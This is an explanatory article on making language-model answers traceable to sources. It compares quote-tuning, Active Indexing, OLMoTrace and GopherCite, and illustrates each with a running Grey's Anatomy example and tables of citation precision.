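Zhang and colleagues report that before quote-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered that the fourteenth season of *Grey's Anatomy* would start on 26 September 2018. After quote-tuning, it gave the correct date, 28 September 2017, in an answer that mostly matches Wikipedia. But a reader who wants to confirm the date has no link to follow, because a Bloom filter records that a string was stored but not where it came from. The answer also says the season has 24 episodes, which the printed reference paragraph doesn't mention, so the reader would need another passage to check that number.

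Zhang and colleagues do not attach sources to the quotes, leaving that to future work. Other researchers have already tried three approaches: training the model to name its source, searching for the source after the model answers, and giving the model documents to quote from.

### Training the model to name its source

Chatbots often produce correctly formatted references to works that don't exist. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots invented 86 per cent and up to 91.4 per cent of their references. Of the references to real works, 24 to 46 per cent contained errors. Those chatbots are now old, but ordinary pre-training still does little to connect a fact with the document it came from.

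In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to cite the pre-training documents behind its answers. They continued pre-training an existing model on documents that contained source identifiers, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and add the right identifier. They fine-tuned it on questions about only some of the documents, and used questions about the others to test whether it could cite a document it had seen only in pre-training.

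The corpus contained 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document combined facts from two to four biographies, and each fact appeared in only one document. One document states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and also mentions people called Brown, Goodwin and Austin. The document's identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first three letters of each surname. A question about Johnston therefore gives the model part of the identifier, but the model must have learned the rest.

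Details of the training made a large difference to how well the model cited its sources. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to use their hardware efficiently, which lets a model connect one document's identifier with another document's facts. This severely harmed citation in early experiments, so Khalifa and colleagues blocked the model from using the text of one document when predicting another. Placing the identifier only at the end of a document also worked poorly, because the model learned to produce it after a whole document but then had to produce it after a question and answer containing a single fact.

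Khalifa and colleagues also trained the model on copies of each document with the sentences reordered, because models recall a fact more flexibly after seeing it in several positions. They report that their method let the model cite its sources on this artificial corpus without much effect on perplexity.

Real documents are harder because they don't state each fact in a fixed template. Huang, Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, scientific papers from arXiv, web pages and a set of invented documents that the models could not have seen before. The collection had about 392 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the Pile. The documents' titles served as identifiers. Whenever the model wrote a citation, software restricted it to titles in the collection, so it could cite the wrong document but could not make up a title.

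Their baseline, Passive Indexing, simply adds the title to the end of each passage. Their own method, Active Indexing, adds practice questions written by another language model, which connect documents and facts in both directions:

- Forward, from source to fact: the question names a document and asks about something in it. One example asks how a television series relates to Jack Arnold's career, according to the article "Jack Arnold (director)".
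- Backward, from fact to source: the question mentions no document. The answer combines passages from several related documents and gives a title after each claim.

The practice material contains 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as many as the documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can include errors, and one of their printed examples contains one. The example places *Alias Smith and Jones*, a western from the early 1970s, in the 1950s and attributes this to the article on Arnold. A model trained on such an example learns to cite a source for a false claim.

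The next table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5 models. For long answers, which are based on Wikipedia and web pages, precision is the percentage of citations whose documents support the claim, as judged by another model. For short answers, it is the percentage of citations that name the expected document.

| Source of the answers | Citation fine-tuning only, 7B | Passive, 7B | Active, 3B | Active, 7B | Active, 14B |
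|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 24.4 | 30.8 |

Active Indexing helped most where Passive Indexing had almost completely failed. On scientific papers, forward practice alone raised the 7B model's precision to 23.6 per cent and backward practice alone raised it to 30.8 per cent. Backward practice probably did better because it closely resembles the test.

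Precision rose with model size in every row, but even the largest model's citations failed the test 59 to 69 per cent of the time. Without the training, size helped much less. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for accuracy on the questions about papers, but none of its citations were right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers couldn't restrict it to the list of titles.

### Why Wikipedia titles are easier

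Without indexing, the 7B model cited Wikipedia correctly about a fifth of the time and scientific papers almost never. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that models memorise many Wikipedia titles in pre-training, and can often guess a title because it names the subject of the question. A question about *Grey's Anatomy* contains most of the title of the article that answers it, but few people could guess the title "Study on nonisothermal crystallization of maleic anhydride grafted polypropylene/montmorillonite nanocomposite" from a question about plastics. Many web pages had no usable title, so the researchers had a language model write one, and no other model could have known these titles in advance.

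Citing the correct article title is weak evidence that a model's answer is correct. On TriviaQA, a one-billion-parameter Llama model cited the correct Wikipedia article for 59.6 per cent of the questions but answered only 34.7 per cent correctly.

Active Indexing teaches the model to do more than guess titles from their meaning. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model on the invented documents alone and ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely their meaning matched each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. The model cited the right document 40.0 per cent of the time when the title was hardest to guess and 55.9 per cent when it was easiest.

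Wrong citations can look convincing. The model correctly gave 19 May as the date of the last game in Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain the date. The right source was an article about amateur sports in the city. Similarly, a model might cite the main article on *Grey's Anatomy* for a date that is in the article on the fourteenth season. The reader would have to open the cited article and search it to discover the mistake.

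A model can also cite the correct document but give a wrong answer, which happened in 6.2 per cent of the examples in a check of short answers. In another 7 per cent, the cited document supported the answer but wasn't the one marked as correct, so the precision figures for short answers are probably a little too low.

Exact quotation could make this kind of citation more reliable. A model trained with Active Indexing ranked the right title first 72.8 per cent of the time when given an excerpt from one of the invented documents, compared with 54.2 per cent when given a question and its own answer. A quote-tuned model's answers contain more of a document's actual wording, so its results might be closer to the higher figure. But the matched phrases are often only a few words long, presumably much shorter than the excerpts in this test.

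Keeping the model up to date also takes a lot of computation, because each new document needs its own practice questions. The longest run for the 7B model took 320 GPU-hours on high-end chips, compared with 43 for Passive Indexing. Once trained, the model can cite sources without a search, but it can't show the passage it relied on.

### Searching for the source afterwards

OLMoTrace shows readers the passages in a model's training data that match its answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues built it for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and listed training documents that contain it. The reader could open a document and usually find the address of the original web page.

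The program works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training data. A stretch can't begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
2. It keeps the stretches with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
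5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the whole answer, and gives the most relevant ones the strongest colour.

The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, and infini-gram's alphabetical index makes it fast. To find the longest match that starts at a particular word, the program looks up the answer from that word to the end. The index almost never contains this whole passage, but the search ends where the passage would belong, and one of the two neighbouring entries begins with the longest match. The program therefore needs only one search for each starting word, and can run many searches at once. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk storage.

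The second step removes many of the stock phrases that can raise a QUIP-Score. The program multiplies the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain unusual names. An earlier version kept the longest stretches. With the change, the share of top-ranked documents that GPT-4o judged relevant rose from 57.1 to 64.3 per cent.

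A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even in a slightly different context. By this measure, 63.3 per cent of the top-ranked documents and 55.1 per cent of the first five were relevant in the final version. More than a third of the top-ranked documents therefore fell short of a standard much lower than supporting the claim.

For the quote-tuned answer about *Grey's Anatomy*, the program would keep only three or four stretches of text, probably including one with the date. The words "premiered on September 28, 2017" may occur in articles about several TV shows that began that day. The ranking should put an article about *Grey's Anatomy* first, since it shares more words with the question. If all the matches came from articles about other shows, the reader would see that too, which they couldn't from highlighting alone.

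Nobody outside Meta could run this search on Llama-2's training data, because it is unpublished. A service could search Wikipedia instead, whatever model wrote the answer. This would show less about where the model learned the phrase, but it would be better for checking facts, because a model's full training data includes sources that no one should trust on facts. For example, when OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the system matched one line to fan fiction about hobbits.

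Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as the cause of an answer, or as "supporting evidence or citations" for it. The model may have learned the fact from other pages with different wording. Huang, Chen and colleagues cite research that found that the training examples that most influence an answer need not contain the fact.

Exact search can also miss the true source after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test of how well OLMoTrace finds the source of computer code after its variables are renamed. Each new name interrupts a match and leaves short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it trailed by 29.7 to 45.3 points, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first and 50 means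 it always ranks second.

Ordinary prose has the same weakness whenever a writer changes a name or reorders a clause. Quote-tuning should reduce the problem because it leaves more of the original wording for the search to find. OLMo would be a good model for testing the two together, since researchers could compare its quotations with Wikipedia and the rest of its training data.

### Quoting from a supplied document

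A model that is given the source text doesn't have to remember the wording. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues took this approach in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Their model, GopherCite, is a version of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The system retrieves documents for a question, and the model writes an answer in its own words with a supporting quotation.

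After the model starts a quotation with a special notation, the software allows only text that reproduces a passage in the retrieved documents. Suppose the model has copied "premiered on September" from the article on the fourteenth season. If the article follows those words only with "28", the model can't write "26", however high a probability it assigns to that number. Because the software tracks which document the model is copying from, it can give the reader the source along with the words.

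An exact quotation may still not answer the question, so Menick and colleagues asked people to judge whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. They then used human preferences to train the model further. According to Huang, Chen and colleagues, GopherCite also learned to decline to answer when it was unsure.

Later systems connect answers and sources more closely. Huang, Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 method that combines passages copied from documents with the model's own words, so that quotations are part of the answer instead of following it. They also describe LongCite (2025), which trains models to cite individual sentences in a long document supplied with the question. Google's Gemini app can check an answer after writing it by highlighting parts of it and showing similar results from Google Search, but these results may not contain the same words.

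For the *Grey's Anatomy* question, such a system could show the words "premiered on September 28, 2017 with a special two-hour premiere" and link to the article. An up-to-date article would also make the model less likely to say that the season was still running. But if the search returned the article on the thirteenth season, the model could copy the wrong date exactly, though the reader could notice the mistake from the article's title.

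Huang, Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the search by asking questions about the invented documents and varying the quality of the retrieved text. For the poor search, they took about four-fifths of the documents from a simple keyword search and the rest from a better method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model used | Good search | Poor search |
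|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents only | 62.2 | 19.8 |
| Memory only, after Active Indexing | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Memory and retrieved documents together | 59.2 | 36.1 |
| Retrieved documents first, then both if they seemed insufficient | 62.5 | 32.9 |

Memory was a useful backup when the search was poor, but added almost nothing when the search was good. For 8.3 per cent of the questions, the good search retrieved misleading documents although the model could answer correctly from memory alone. The system that tried the documents first answered only 6 per cent of these questions correctly, so misleading documents nearly always led it to a wrong answer. The experiment measured correct answers rather than exact quotation, but a model that quotes from misleading documents faces the same problem.

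### When to quote from memory

A model that quotes from memory needs no search before it starts to write and no documents in its prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues estimate that a retrieval system processes about 130 times as many input tokens per question as a model that cites from memory. A model can also quote from memory without a connection to a search service, though the reader would still need some way to check that the quote matches its source.

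Quotations from memory can also fit an answer better than copied passages. For example, the quote-tuned model worked Wikipedia's words about Kareem Abdul-Jabbar into its own sentence. Worledge and colleagues found that answers made mostly of separate quotations were less useful, and quoting from memory might avoid some of that loss.

The time saving shrinks when a reader wants a source, because a program then has to search for one. This search can run while the reader starts on the answer, and its results don't have to pass through the model. This could work well for questions about familiar subjects. For recent events, private documents and passages the model never memorised, retrieval is the only one of these methods that can supply the right words.

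Zhang and colleagues did not try combining quote-tuning with retrieval. A developer could do so by letting the quote-tuned model answer first, then searching a full index of Wikipedia for its quotations. If a name, number or date in the answer had no match in a relevant article, the system could retrieve such an article and have the model quote the passage. In the *Grey's Anatomy* answer, this might confirm the date and prompt a check of "currently ongoing".

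Developers could also apply quote-tuning to retrieved text. They would give the model a few documents with each question, sample several answers, and calculate the QUIP-Score against those documents alone. Matches with unrelated articles would not raise the score, and the program could identify the source of each quotation. But the model might learn to copy whatever documents it received, so the training would need to include irrelevant ones and favour answers that did not use them.

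| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote-tuning with a Bloom filter | Marked phrases occur in the trusted corpus, apart from rare false matches | Memorised text and a filter of the corpus | The reader gets no source, and a phrase may come from an article on another subject |
| Naming a source from memory, as in Active Indexing | The cited title exists, if software restricts the choice of titles | Further training on every document the model may cite | Most citations failed in the main tests, and the model can't show the passage |
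| Searching afterwards, as in OLMoTrace | The marked words occur in the documents shown | A full index of the training data, or of a trusted corpus | Documents may be irrelevant or unreliable, and small changes in wording break a match |
| Quoting from supplied documents, as in GopherCite | The quotation is exact and its document is known | A search and a longer prompt for each question | The search may return the wrong document, or the quotation may not support the answer |
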